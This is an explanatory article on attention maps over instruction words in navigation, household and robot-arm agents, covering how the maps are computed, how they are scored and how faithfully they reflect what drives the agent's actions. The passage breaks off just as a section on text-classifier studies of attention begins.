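# Attention maps over instruction words in embodied agents: what they show and when they are reliable

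## What does an attention map over instruction words picture?

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body in a virtual building, that chooses its actions based on what its camera shows and an instruction in ordinary language. Many such agents contain an attention mechanism, a computation that gives every word of the instruction a share between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, each time the agent acts. An attention map shows these weights in a grid, with the words along one axis, the time steps along the other, and larger weights shaded darker. Researchers usually take the dark cells to mark the words the agent is acting on. This is an inference, since the map shows only the weights, and it may be right or wrong for a given agent.

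### The tasks

Most of the maps discussed here come from navigation, simulated housework and tabletop manipulation.

In room-to-room navigation, an agent starts somewhere inside a photographed building and must find where a written route description ends. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), built from panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. It contains 21,567 instructions, three for each of 7,189 paths, averaging 29 words each. One instruction ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The agent moves from one photographed viewpoint to the next and succeeds if it stops less than 3 metres from the goal. The paper's neural network succeeded in 20.4% of test episodes in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 86.4% for people.

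R4R joins two R2R paths end to start, along with their instructions, according to *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023). Ku, Anderson and colleagues collected spoken instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu for RxR, a larger related dataset, and recorded how each annotator moved through the virtual building (*Room-Across-Room*, 2020). RxR has 126,069 instructions averaging 78 words, according to *HOP* (2022), a paper on pre-training navigation agents.

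The household tasks come from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which sets agents chores in 120 simulated rooms. Each instruction opens with a goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and continues with step-by-step directions. The agent chooses from 13 actions: five that move it or tilt its view, seven that handle objects, and a stop. An expert demonstration takes about 50 actions. In *Are you doing what I say?*, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 6.7 steps per training instruction, at about 12 words each, so an agent faces some 90 words including the goal. ALFRED also labels the time span for each step, or sub-instruction. These labels make it unusually useful for scoring attention maps, because they identify which words should matter at a given moment.

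The common benchmark for manipulation is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. One suite, LIBERO-Spatial, puts two identical bowls on the table that differ only in position. Other suites vary the objects or the goals, and ten long tasks chain several actions. Current models have little room for improvement on the benchmark, as *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) places the top tier at 96–99% success.

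Such scores are poor evidence of how a policy uses words, though. On the ten long tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the encoded task description with an encoded label such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference. A policy that sees a small fixed set of tasks only needs to tell them apart. Their transformer policies also took in the whole instruction as a single token, so there are no separate word tokens to map attention over. Word-level maps on LIBERO require a model that takes in the instruction as separate tokens, as the newer robot models do.

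### One step of attention, with numbers

Attention needs a query, which is a list of numbers computed from the agent's current state, and for each word a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from that word. In the transformer version, which Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *VLN BERT*, use for a navigation agent, the weight on word $j$ at time $t$ is

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj}\, v_j .$$

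The dot product $q_t \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query matches the key, and $d$ is the length of each of these two lists. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, turn the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output $z_t$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share, and the rest of the network computes the action from $z_t$.

Suppose an agent standing in front of a sofa is given the instruction "pass the sofa, turn left". In this example, the numbers are invented and $d = 4$. The agent's query is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key of "sofa" is (2, 1, 3, 2), so their dot product is 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, and dividing by √4 gives a scaled score of 3. If the scaled scores of the five words are, in order, 2, 0, 3, 1 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 20.09, 2.72 and 2.72, which sum to 33.9. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of 0.22,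 0.03, 0.59, 0.08 and 0.08.

Suppose the first number in each word's value pushes the agent towards moving forward and the second towards turning left. The values are (2, 0) for "pass", (0, 0) for "the", (1, 0) for "sofa", (0, 1) for "turn" and (0, 3) for "left". The weighted sum is (1.03, 0.32), and the agent moves forward.

At the next step the camera shows the far end of the sofa, the query is different, and so are the weights. Stacking three steps gives a small map:

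| Time step and action | pass | the | sofa | turn | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, move forward | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2, turn left | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 3, stop | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Each row compares the words at one time step. Its weights add up to 1, so some word always has the highest weight, even when the instruction hardly matters at that step. Each column follows one word through the episode and has no fixed total. When an agent works through a long instruction in order, the map should ideally show a dark band moving from the first words to the last.

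An attention map doesn't show the values that the weights multiply. At step 1, "sofa" has almost three times the weight of "pass", but it adds 0.59 to the push forward while "pass" adds 0.44, because the value of "pass" is larger. The map also doesn't show the context mixed into each word. Keys and values come from an encoder that has already combined each word with its neighbours, so the column labelled "sofa" may well represent "pass the sofa".

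### The first maps

The practice goes back at least to Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015), in *Listen, Attend, and Walk*. Their agent followed written routes through virtual hallways with patterned floors and with easels, lamps and chairs at the intersections. One recurrent network, a network that processes a sequence element by element while carrying a memory along, encoded the sentence in both directions. A second one produced the actions. Between the two sat what the authors called an aligner, which scored each word with a small learned layer instead of a dot product:

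$$\text{score}_{tj} = w \cdot \tanh(A\,h_j + B\,x_j + C\,s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the state of the action network, $x_j$ is the word on its own, and $h_j$ is the word as encoded in its sentence. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the vector $w$ are learned. A softmax and a weighted sum follow as before.

The idea came from machine translation, where "alignment" is a natural word for it because an output word usually translates some input word. Actions correspond to words less neatly. Five moves down a corridor may all correspond to the same phrase, and a stop may correspond to nothing in the instruction.

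Mei and colleagues interpreted the attention weights as showing which parts of the sentence were most salient to the current action. One of their figures shows how words align with actions across several sentences of route instructions. They present this figure as a visualization of what the aligner learned, but they did not test whether changing a highlighted word changed where the agent went.

They also trained a model in which every word always had the same weight, so its map would be a uniform grey. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.98% to 68.05% on single sentences and from 26.07% to 25.04% on whole paragraphs. Removing the sentence encoder instead lowered single-sentence accuracy much more, to 61.63%. Since the model did almost as well without learned weights, good navigation doesn't show that the original map is reliable. The result doesn't refute that map either, because a model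 trained with uniform weights may have found another way to do the job.

Researchers continued to interpret attention as a sign of which inputs matter to a model after agent architectures changed. Anderson and colleagues wrote that attention in their R2R agent serves "to identify the most relevant parts of the navigation instruction". *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026), a study of how detailed an instruction should be, makes a coarser version of this claim, about vision against language rather than single words. It says the attention of a model's action tokens "reveals which input modalities" the model prioritizes.

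### Many maps in one model

The 2015 agent had one set of weights per time step, so it made sense to speak of "the" attention map. A transformer has several layers, each with several attention heads, which are separate copies of the computation above with their own learned queries, keys and values. The navigation agent of Hong and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each time step produces 144 rows of weights that could serve as the map. Hong and colleagues get a single row by averaging the raw scores of the last layer's 12 heads and applying softmax to the result.

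Averaging attention weights across heads can produce a pattern that no single head has. If half the heads put nearly all their weight on "sofa" and the other half nearly all of theirs on "left", the average shows about half the weight on each word and hides the split between heads.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), the robot policies that now dominate manipulation research, add more choices. A VLA adds a way to output movements to a backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images and text. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, use the backbone itself to output movements as tokens. Others attach a separate module for movement, called an action expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two models of this second type. One, π0.5, pairs a 300-million-parameter expert with a backbone made of a 2.6-billion-parameter language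 model and a 400-million-parameter vision encoder. The expert turns random noise into a short run of movements, called a chunk, by predicting step by step how to change the noise. It is trained to predict the difference between a demonstrated chunk and the noise.

The expert gets information about the scene and the instruction only by attending to the backbone. In π0.5, the expert and the backbone share their attention layers. In GR00T N1.7, the expert has 32 layers that alternate between self-attention among its own tokens and cross-attention, which uses queries from the expert and keys and values from the backbone. By default, a mask lets the cross-attention reach the word tokens only in every fourth layer, so only those layers can produce a map over the instruction words.

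There is also more than one query. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* counts one action token per dimension of movement per step of the chunk, so an arm with 7 dimensions and a chunk of 8 steps would have 56 queries in every head of every layer. All of these have to be reduced to a single row. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) averages over heads, query tokens and layers, and measures at a different component in each model, wherever language passes into action generation. Sun and colleagues report the first layer of the module that outputs movements, which they call the action head. Both choices are defensible, but they measure different quantities, so the numbers aren't comparable across papers.

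An attention map over instruction words also depends on what else is in the softmax. In the 2015 model, the softmax covered only the words. In many VLAs it also covers image patches, so the words together may receive only a small part of the total attention. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of one model, one with an action head initialized as a copy of the backbone's last layers and the other with an action head initialized randomly. Over 64 test runs each, the instruction received on average 0.233 of the attention in the first version and 0.055 in the second. Rescaling both maps so that the word weights add up to 1 would remove this fourfold difference.

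### Action-to-word and word-to-image attention

The phrase "language attention" can refer to two computations. In action-to-word attention, which the table above shows, the query comes from the part of the model that produces actions and the keys come from the instruction words. In word-to-image attention, the query comes from a word and the keys come from regions of the camera image, so it is natural to display it as a photo with a bright patch where, say, the token "bowl" draws its information.

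If the attention map for "bowl" highlights the correct bowl, the encoding of the word has drawn on the right part of the scene. This is a step towards grounding, which means connecting a word to the thing it refers to and using that connection to act. However, the map doesn't show whether the action uses that encoding. An action may also put heavy weight on "bowl" even if the agent has never connected the word to the correct object.

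*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates the encoding of the inputs, when words and image patches exchange information, from the later generation of actions, when action tokens attend to both. In π0.5, words and patches can attend to each other. OpenVLA places the image patches before the text and lets tokens attend only to what precedes them, so words can attend to the patches but not the reverse. In Hong and colleagues' agent, words supply keys and values but no queries during navigation, so they do not attend to the image at that stage.

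Shi and colleagues also draw heatmaps, but theirs show a third quantity, the average attention from action tokens to image patches. They compare it with the outlines of the relevant objects, which the simulator supplies. These weights don't measure attention to words, so a bright bowl in the heatmap doesn't show how much the model attended to the word "bowl". The instruction may still have influenced the weights indirectly.

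### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. It is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse with attention maps, because people naturally judge a map by whether its darkest words are the ones a person would have picked.

In one run reported by Sun and colleagues, the task was to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it. The tokens with the most attention were "put" and "assistant", although "assistant" is a role marker from the prompt template and not part of the instruction. "Black" and "bowl" received less. Sun and colleagues suggest that "assistant" may be a sink token, one that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. Across all runs, with the role markers left out of the ranking, the top words were names of objects and places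 such as "stove", "rack" and "cookie". The aggregate looks more sensible than the single map, but neither establishes what caused the arm's movements. Sun and colleagues warn that learned attention need not match the words a person would stress, and they do not treat the pattern as proof of grounding.

Occasionally an attention map is faithful by construction. Hong and colleagues use the averaged attention over the candidate directions directly as the probabilities of going each way, so a map of those weights shows the agent's decision. The same isn't guaranteed for their weights over words, which feed into further computation, and how that computation uses them is an open question.

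An experimenter can test this question by changing the words. Let $\Delta_{tj}$ be how much the action at time $t$ changes when the experimenter replaces word $j$ and leaves everything else the same. If the map is faithful, $\Delta_{tj}$ should be large where $\alpha_{tj}$ is large and close to zero where $\alpha_{tj}$ is close to zero. In the small map above, replacing "left" with "right" at step 2 should reverse the turn, and replacing "sofa" with "lamp" at that step should have almost no effect.

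In a word-swap test, the new word has to call for a different action, because even a perfect agent should act the same after a synonym. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore use graded changes: synonyms, more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, objects absent from the scene, and finally an empty instruction. The image and the history should also stay the same, because one changed action early in an episode alters everything the camera sees afterwards, so they sample 10,000 single steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. A changed action shows only that the word had influence. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that their method can't show whether the model interpreted the new word correctly, because they compare every prediction with the original demonstration.

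The prediction can fail in two separate ways. A dark word may not affect the action, and researchers have long disputed how far that discredits attention as an explanation. Or a pale word may change the action, perhaps because the encoder had already copied its content into a neighbouring word's column. The second failure is probably worse for someone who uses the map to check what a robot will respond to, because the map gives them no reason to test the word that matters.

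## How is a map scored, and what have maps of trained agents shown?

### Reading by eye

Most published attention maps are not scored. Researchers print one or two maps and describe where the dark cells are. For an agent that follows a route, they usually look for a dark band that moves through the text in order.

Hong and colleagues found such a band in their transformer agent, using much more data than is usual. Their map averages the final layer's weights over every instruction in R2R's validation set of unfamiliar buildings. Because instructions and routes differ in length, they first rescaled each episode to a grid of 80 words and 15 steps. They made one version with the query from the state token, the agent's running summary of the episode, and another with the query from the image token for the direction the agent chose. In both versions, the weight moves from the beginning of the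 instruction to the end, and they conclude that the state records how much of the instruction the agent has completed.

The average covers so many episodes that the band is very unlikely to be an accident of one route. But the average doesn't show what a single episode looks like. Individual maps can jump back and forth, or stay on one phrase for half the route, and still average to a smooth diagonal if early words tend to get more weight at early steps.

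Hong and colleagues also print the maps for one six-step route, which starts with "Exit the bedroom" and ends just past two chairs. Here too the final layer's weights move through the text in order, but other layers look different. At the fourth step, the candidate directions attend to the whole instruction in the first two layers and more to its middle part in layers 3 to 6. From about layer 6 on, most of the attention goes to the image tokens. Someone who saw only the first layer's weights at that step would probably not guess that the agent was halfway through.

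In *Improving Cross-Modal Alignment in Vision Language Navigation via Syntactic Information*, Li, Tan and Bansal (2021) used maps to compare two agents on one instruction, which leads past some shelves, out of a garage and up to the opening of a wine cellar. Their baseline kept attending to the same phrases, such as "past the shelves" and "wine cellar", along the route. Their own agent, which adds a grammatical analysis of each sentence, attended first to "walk past the shelves" and then to "out of the garage", and it stopped at the right opening. They take this as a sign that their agent matches words to the scene better.

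The two maps look very different, but their columns don't represent the same thing. The syntax-aware agent, unlike the baseline, encodes each word using a dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which, so a verb's encoding includes information from the words that depend on it. Its weight on "walk" is therefore weight on something like "walk past the shelves".

The printed example covers only one instruction, so it can't show whether the baseline's attention usually stays in the same place. If it does, an agent can navigate nearly as well without moving its attention through the text, since the baseline reached its goal in 45.3% of validation episodes in unfamiliar buildings and the syntax-aware agent in 49.0%. If the baseline's attention usually moves, the example is misleading about the baseline.

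*The Road to Know-Where* (2021) likewise bases its interpretation on a single R2R route. Attention starts on "exit the room", moves to "turn left" and then to "proceed through the room", and reaches the end of the instruction as the agent arrives at a bathroom.

### How authors pick what to print

Authors seldom explain why they chose the episode they print. Chiang and colleagues say they drew their maps from the first sample in one of ALFRED's validation sets. This is a good rule because it prevents them from choosing a flattering case, but it still yields only one.

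Perincherry, Krantz and Lee (2025) used a much more selective procedure in *Do Visual Imaginations Improve Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents?*, and they disclose it. Their agent receives generated pictures of the landmarks in its instruction, such as a picture of a pool table for the phrase "pool table". To illustrate how the agent uses the pictures, they took random pairs of picture and phrase and looked at the first moment when the object came into view, focusing on the attention heads in which the picture attended most strongly to its own phrase. They state that their examples therefore show the right phrase "by construction", and that the patterns don't directly imply a causal link to the agent's decisions. The selection is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show where the same heads attend in the camera images.

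Choosing heads in this way would make a map poor evidence that an agent attends to the right word. If an agent has 144 heads and each gives its highest weight to a random word in a 29-word instruction, the chance that at least one head favors a given word is 1 − (28/29)^144, or about 99%. Real heads are neither random nor independent, but the calculation shows why finding some head that highlights "sofa" when the agent is in front of a sofa is weak evidence.

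Maps of failed episodes are even rarer. *MLANet* (2023) shows two for an agent whose training loss shapes its attention. In one, the weights oscillate, and in the other, they stay on a single sub-instruction. Without failures to compare, a reader can't tell whether a moving band of attention is associated with success or appears in every episode.

### The Boundary Adherence Score

Instead of judging maps by eye, Chiang and colleagues computed a Boundary Adherence Score (BAS). This is the fraction of time steps at which the most heavily weighted word lies in the correct sub-instruction, which they took from ALFRED's time labels.

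Let $\alpha_{t,j}^{(k)}$ be the weight at time $t$ on the $k$-th word of sub-instruction $j$, and let $f(t)$ be the sub-instruction that the label gives for time $t$. Then

$$f_M(t) = \arg\max_j \max_k \alpha_{t,j}^{(k)}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f_M(t) = f(t)\right].$$

The inner maximum finds the strongest word in each sub-instruction, and the outer one finds the sub-instruction whose strongest word beats the others. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two sub-instructions agree and 0 if they don't. (The published formula divides by the number of words instead of the number of time steps $T$. This is evidently a slip, since the sum runs over the camera images.)

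In an invented example, the instruction is "walk to the sink, pick up the mug, turn to the coffee maker". The expert needs three time steps for the first part, one for the second and two for the third.

| Time step | Part under way | Strongest word | Its weight | Part it belongs to | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, walk to the sink | sink | 0.41 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1, walk to the sink | sink | 0.35 | 1 | yes |
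| 3 | 1, walk to the sink | mug | 0.30 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 2, pick up the mug | mug | 0.52 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 3, turn to the coffee maker | mug | 0.27 | 2 | no |
| 6 | 3, turn to the coffee maker | coffee | 0.38 | 3 | yes |

Four of the six steps match, so the BAS is 4/6, or 0.67.

The miss at step 3 may be sensible behavior. The agent is arriving at the sink and its attention has already moved to the mug. Chiang and colleagues note that an agent working through short instructions may need to look one ahead to know whether it has finished the current one. The miss at step 5 depends on how the map is scored. The word "mug" has the highest single weight, but the five words of "turn to the coffee maker" could together hold 0.60. In that case, a score that added up the weights within each part would count the step as a match, and the total would be 5/6.

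BAS also doesn't depend on which word in the sub-instruction has the highest weight, or on how high that weight is. A peak on "the" before "sink" counts as much as a peak on "sink", and a weight of 0.27 counts as much as one of 0.90 if each is the highest at its step. Because the labels are for expert demonstrations, the score measures the model's attention along the expert's route. Its attention may be quite different when it has left that route, for example by going to the wrong part of the kitchen.

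Chiang and colleagues give the expected score for random weights over the instructions as 0.294 in rooms that the agents saw in training and 0.328 in new rooms, so a BAS of 0.35 indicates almost no tracking. Both baselines are well above the 14% or so expected from a random choice among seven equally likely sub-instructions. This is probably because sub-instructions that take more actions also tend to have more words, so a random word often falls in the part that is under way for most of the episode.

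### The gradient version

Chiang and colleagues compute a second version of BAS that doesn't use attention. For every word they take the size of a gradient,

$$g_{t,j}^{(k)} = \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(a_t)}{\partial e_j^{(k)}} \right\|_2,$$

where $e_j^{(k)}$ is the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input of the network, and $\mathcal{L}(a_t)$ is the training loss for the action at time $t$. The rest of the procedure stays the same, with $g$ in place of $\alpha$.

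The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a tiny change in the word's embedding, along every path through the network. An attention weight covers only one of these paths. If the encoder has copied the content of "left" into the column for "turn", the attention weight falls on "turn", but the gradient for "left" still includes the influence of "left" through that column.

The gradient version, however, cannot replace changing the words, because a gradient describes only very small changes in the embedding, and replacing "left" with "right" is a large one. It also ranks the words within each time step regardless of how much any of them matters. When the model is almost certain of the correct action, all the gradients shrink towards zero, but one is still the largest, and the score counts that step as much as any other.

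The attention and gradient versions of BAS can disagree. When Chiang and colleagues used the labels to force an agent's attention onto the correct sub-instruction, the attention version rose to 0.989 in familiar rooms, but the gradient version reached only 0.736. So even with a nearly perfect attention score, the most influential word by the gradient measure was outside the correct sub-instruction at about a quarter of the time steps. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the encoder carries information across the boundaries between sub-instructions.

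### Two household agents

Chiang and colleagues scored two agents. Seq2Seq, the baseline that came with ALFRED, is a recurrent network that learned to imitate the expert. MOCA, a later agent, has one branch that chooses the action and another that marks which object in the camera image to handle. The table gives their scores and the share of validation tasks each completed.

| Agent and rooms | BAS from attention | BAS from gradients | Random level | Tasks completed |
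|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, familiar | 0.589 | 0.593 | 0.294 | 3.7% |
| Seq2Seq, new | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.328 | 0.0% |
| MOCA, familiar | 0.450 | 0.384 | 0.294 | 19.2% |
| MOCA, new | 0.436 | 0.348 | 0.328 | 3.8% |

In familiar rooms, both agents attend to the correct sub-instruction more often than random weights would. Seq2Seq does so twice as often. In new rooms, Seq2Seq exceeds the random level by only 0.026, which is small compared with the spread of about 0.18 between episodes.

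MOCA aligns worse than Seq2Seq in familiar rooms but completes five times as many tasks there. Chiang and colleagues hypothesized that alignment is key to success, but they concede that the ability to align "might not be very indicative" of the final result. One possible explanation is that MOCA has a separate branch for marking objects. A household task fails if the agent picks up the wrong object, so this branch could raise the success rate regardless of how the other branch uses the step-by-step words. The comparison shows that a high BAS doesn't guarantee a capable agent and that a capable agent can have a mediocre BAS. It can't show that alignment is useless, because it covers only two agents, which differ in many ways.

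The two versions of the score agree closely for Seq2Seq but not for MOCA in new rooms. MOCA's attention peaks in the correct sub-instruction 43.6% of the time, clearly above random, while its gradients do so 34.8% of the time, barely above random. Anyone who looked only at MOCA's attention maps would think it tracks sub-instructions better than its gradients indicate.

### Attention that follows the clock

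All of these results share a weakness. Agents carry out instructions roughly in order, so the correct place in the text moves forward over time. Attention that moved forward with elapsed time, regardless of what the camera showed, would also produce a dark diagonal and a high BAS.

The agents could do this because a recurrent network can count its steps. Seq2Seq and MOCA are even trained explicitly to do so, since one of their auxiliary losses trains them to predict $t/T$, the fraction of the episode that has passed. This loss doesn't seem to produce the alignment, since a Seq2Seq model trained without it still scored 0.567 in familiar rooms. But a network may learn to count steps without being explicitly trained to.

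Random weights are a poor comparison here, because they have no order at all. A better one would be a constant-rate baseline, a pointer that moves through the text at an even speed and ignores both the images and the meaning of the words. For an instruction of $L$ words and an episode of $T$ steps, it points at step $t$ to word number

$$\left\lceil \frac{L\,(t - \tfrac{1}{2})}{T} \right\rceil ,$$

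where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example with the mug, $L$ is 13 and $T$ is 6, so the pointer falls on words 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. These are "to", "sink", "up", "mug", "to" and "coffee", which belong to parts 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Only step 3 is wrong. The pointer scores 5/6 and beats the agent in the table, which scored 4/6.

If a trained agent did no better than such a pointer on real data, its BAS would not be evidence that it uses what it sees to track its progress. Something other than elapsed time would have to explain a clearly higher score. The pointer has an unfair advantage because it is given the episode's length in advance. A stricter version would move at the average speed found in the training data. Chiang and colleagues report only the random level, so we don't know how much of the 0.589 a pointer could reach.

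A more informative test would use only the time steps where the pointer and the label disagree, such as when the agent takes unusually long to cross the first room. The pointer is wrong on those steps by definition. In that case, an agent that tracks its progress should keep attending to the words about the first room until it has crossed it.

The averaged map of Hong and colleagues is especially open to this objection. They resampled every episode to 80 words and 15 steps, which removed the differences in pace between episodes that could have distinguished tracking from timing. A pointer moving at a constant rate would produce a perfect diagonal on that grid. They argue that a moving band reflects completed instructions because R2R's sub-instructions and the corresponding stretches of path come in the same order. That order is real, but it also makes tracking and timing hard to separate.

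The best evidence on the matter, though indirect, is that Seq2Seq's validation score fell from 0.589 in familiar rooms to 0.354 in new ones. Attention that depended only on elapsed time should work about as well in both. The instructions for new rooms have nearly the same form, averaging 6.3 steps of 12.6 words instead of 6.8 steps of 12.1. New tasks alone don't explain the drop, because Seq2Seq scored as well on the validation tasks in familiar rooms as on its training data (0.590). So its attention must have depended on the images.

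This isn't grounding, though. Seq2Seq may have learned what particular rooms look like at particular stages of a task, and a new room offers none of these cues. Or the network may in fact count its steps, and unfamiliar images may disturb the count. Either way, its maps from familiar rooms are little help in predicting how it will attend elsewhere.

MOCA's attention score hardly changed in new rooms, going from 0.450 to 0.436. This could happen if its attention simply moves through the instruction as time passes, or if its ability to track the instruction carries over to new rooms. Chiang and colleagues' numbers can't distinguish the two, although MOCA's weak gradient score in new rooms makes the second explanation less plausible.

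### Scoring robot models

BAS needs an instruction with several steps and a label for the step under way. Data for robot arms often have neither, since a typical instruction is one short sentence such as "put the bowl in the drawer". Researchers who study VLAs therefore tend to measure attention more coarsely, by how much of it goes from the action tokens to the instruction as a whole and how much goes to the images.

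A score of this kind still depends on which attention weights one reads. Besides the component, head and layer, one must choose the denoising step in models such as π0.5. Their action expert runs several times to turn noise into one chunk of movement, and each run has its own attention weights. *MotionMEM* (2026) studies a robot model with a memory of past motion. For each layer, it averages the expert's attention to that memory over heads, action tokens and denoising steps. It then averages within each episode and finally across 200 episodes, weighting episodes equally so that long ones don't dominate the result.

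Examining layers separately is usually safer than averaging them, because attention shifts with depth. *EWAM* (2026) studies a model that predicts future camera frames along with its actions. The model's shallow layers attend strongly to the current image, but this attention declines quickly with depth as attention to the predicted frames rises. The two shares cross at layer 13. An average over all layers would show moderate attention to both and hide this change.

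The sizes of the groups matter as well. A group with many tokens collects a large share even if no single token in it gets much. *EWAM* therefore also reports what it calls enrichment, the group's share of the attention divided by the share it would get if all tokens had equal weight:

$$E_S = \frac{\text{attention on group } S}{n_S / n},$$

where $n_S$ is the number of tokens in the group and $n$ the total number. A value above 1 means that the group gets more than its size alone would give it. *MotionMEM* uses the same ratio for parts of its memory.

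Correcting for the number of tokens can change whether an instruction counts as favored or neglected. In *EWAM*, every sequence has 501 non-text tokens and between 59 and 85 text tokens, depending on the task. Suppose the text gets 12% of the attention. With 59 text tokens, an equal division would give it 10.5%, so the enrichment is 1.14 and the text counts as favored. With 85, the equal share is 14.5%, so the enrichment is 0.83 and the text counts as neglected. In *EWAM*'s own comparison of image tokens and predicted frames, where the frames have twice as many tokens, the correction moved the crossing point by only one layer, to layer 14.

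Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *MOSAIC-VLA* how strongly the number of tokens can affect attention shares. They merged neighbouring image tokens in the VLA π0.5 to make it faster. When they merged every four into one, the ratio of visual to non-visual attention fell to about a quarter of its former value, as expected if each token kept roughly its old match score. If the images had held 60% of the attention before, they would hold about 26% afterwards, and the share for everything else, including the instruction, would rise from 40% to about 74%. A researcher who compared the two models by raw shares might conclude that the second relied far more on language, although nobody had changed how it handles words.

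The total share of attention on a group of tokens can matter a great deal to what the robot does, even though it depends partly on how many tokens the group contains. Zhou and colleagues also kept all the image tokens but reduced the action path's attention to them to about a quarter of its normal share, and π0.5's success on 200 LIBERO test conditions fell from 99.0% to 53.0%. Dividing the total share by the number of tokens shows instead which group the model favours token for token. It is sensible to report both figures, though neither shows which words receive the attention.

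### What shares have shown about instruction detail

*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* is one of the few studies to use shares of this kind to test a hypothesis about language use. It examines how the level of detail in instructions affects a VLA that learns from them. The agent works in a grid world with 20 household tasks and gets a new instruction whenever its situation changes. A fine instruction might be to move towards a bar of soap, while a coarse one might be to reduce the number of teapots that aren't on the stove, leaving the agent to work out the steps.

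The study sorts instructions by how many facts the agent must keep track of at once. Soaking a rag involves three: the agent is at the sink, it holds the rag, and the tap is on. Agents trained and tested on the same level of detail did well with fine instructions, worse with medium ones and better again with coarse ones, although one would expect success to fall steadily as the number of facts grows.

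The proposed explanation is that agents trained on coarse instructions largely stop using them. A coarse instruction is easy to guess from the image. For example, a teapot beside a stove leaves few possible instructions, so the agent can learn to act on the image alone. If this is right, action tokens should attend less to text and more to images as the instructions go from medium to coarse.

To check this, the study adds up the attention weights from all action tokens in a layer to each kind of input, averages these sums over heads and samples, and rescales them to sum to 1. It then counts how many of the model's 32 layers show the share moving in the predicted direction. If the level of detail made no difference, about 16 layers would agree with the prediction by chance. The study did this for three models that share a backbone but produce actions differently. One produces action tokens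 one after another (autoregressive), one produces them all at once (parallel), and one uses discrete diffusion, which fills in a chunk of actions over several rounds.

| Change in attention share | Autoregressive | Parallel | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text share rises from fine to medium | 25 of 32 layers | 5 | 17 |
| Text share falls from medium to coarse | 4 | 9 | 23 |
| Image share rises from medium to coarse | 21 | 5 | 24 |

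Only the diffusion model fits the explanation, with 23 and 24 layers in the predicted direction. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* is generous in describing the autoregressive model as a weaker case of the same pattern, because that model's text share fell in only 4 of 32 layers. In the other 28, coarse instructions got at least as much attention as medium ones. The study used a one-sided test, which can only detect a trend in the predicted direction and returns a p-value of 1.0 for this result. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.00001. The study reports no consistent trends for the parallel model, but its image share did not rise in 27 of 32 layers, which is a fairly consistent trend against the prediction. All of these p-values are too extreme because the layers of one network aren't independent, and this applies equally to the results that support the hypothesis.

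The instructions also differ in length. Medium instructions average 38.6 words and coarse ones 33.6, and the study doesn't divide the attention shares by the number of tokens. Coarse text should therefore lose some attention simply because it is shorter, and the diffusion model shows this trend. The autoregressive model's trends are harder to attribute to length, since its text share rose each time the text got shorter.

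The agents' behavior supports the explanation much more strongly. When the experimenters removed the instructions, agents trained on fine instructions lost 36.3 percentage points of success and agents trained on coarse ones lost 20.0. Given only a statement of the overall goal, the coarse-trained agents succeeded in 15.6% of episodes, hardly more than the 12.8% with no text. The coarse-trained agents also coped well with instructions at a level of detail they had not trained on, whereas the fine-trained agents' success fell from 34.9% on the simplest instructions to 10.8% on those that involve two facts at once. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* treats the attention shares as a supplementary diagnostic, and in two of its three models they would have led to the wrong conclusion about the text, or to none.

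## Why can a word with high attention have little effect on the action?

A word's attention weight is its share of a sum. Its effect on the action also depends on the values being summed and on how close the agent is to choosing a different action. In the small map of the agent beside a sofa, "sofa" has a weight of 0.59 and "pass" has 0.22. If an experimenter swaps these weights, the push forward rises from 1.03 to 1.40 and the push to the left stays at 0.32, so the agent still moves forward. A reader of the new map would attribute the same action to a different word. The weights still matter, however, because swapping those of "sofa" and "left" would make the agent turn.

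Most evidence on how often this happens comes from text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Like the early agents, the classifiers in the early studies have a recurrent encoder that reads the words and one attention layer that weights them. The results therefore apply more directly to Mei and colleagues' agent than to a VLA with many layers.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on tasks such as judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

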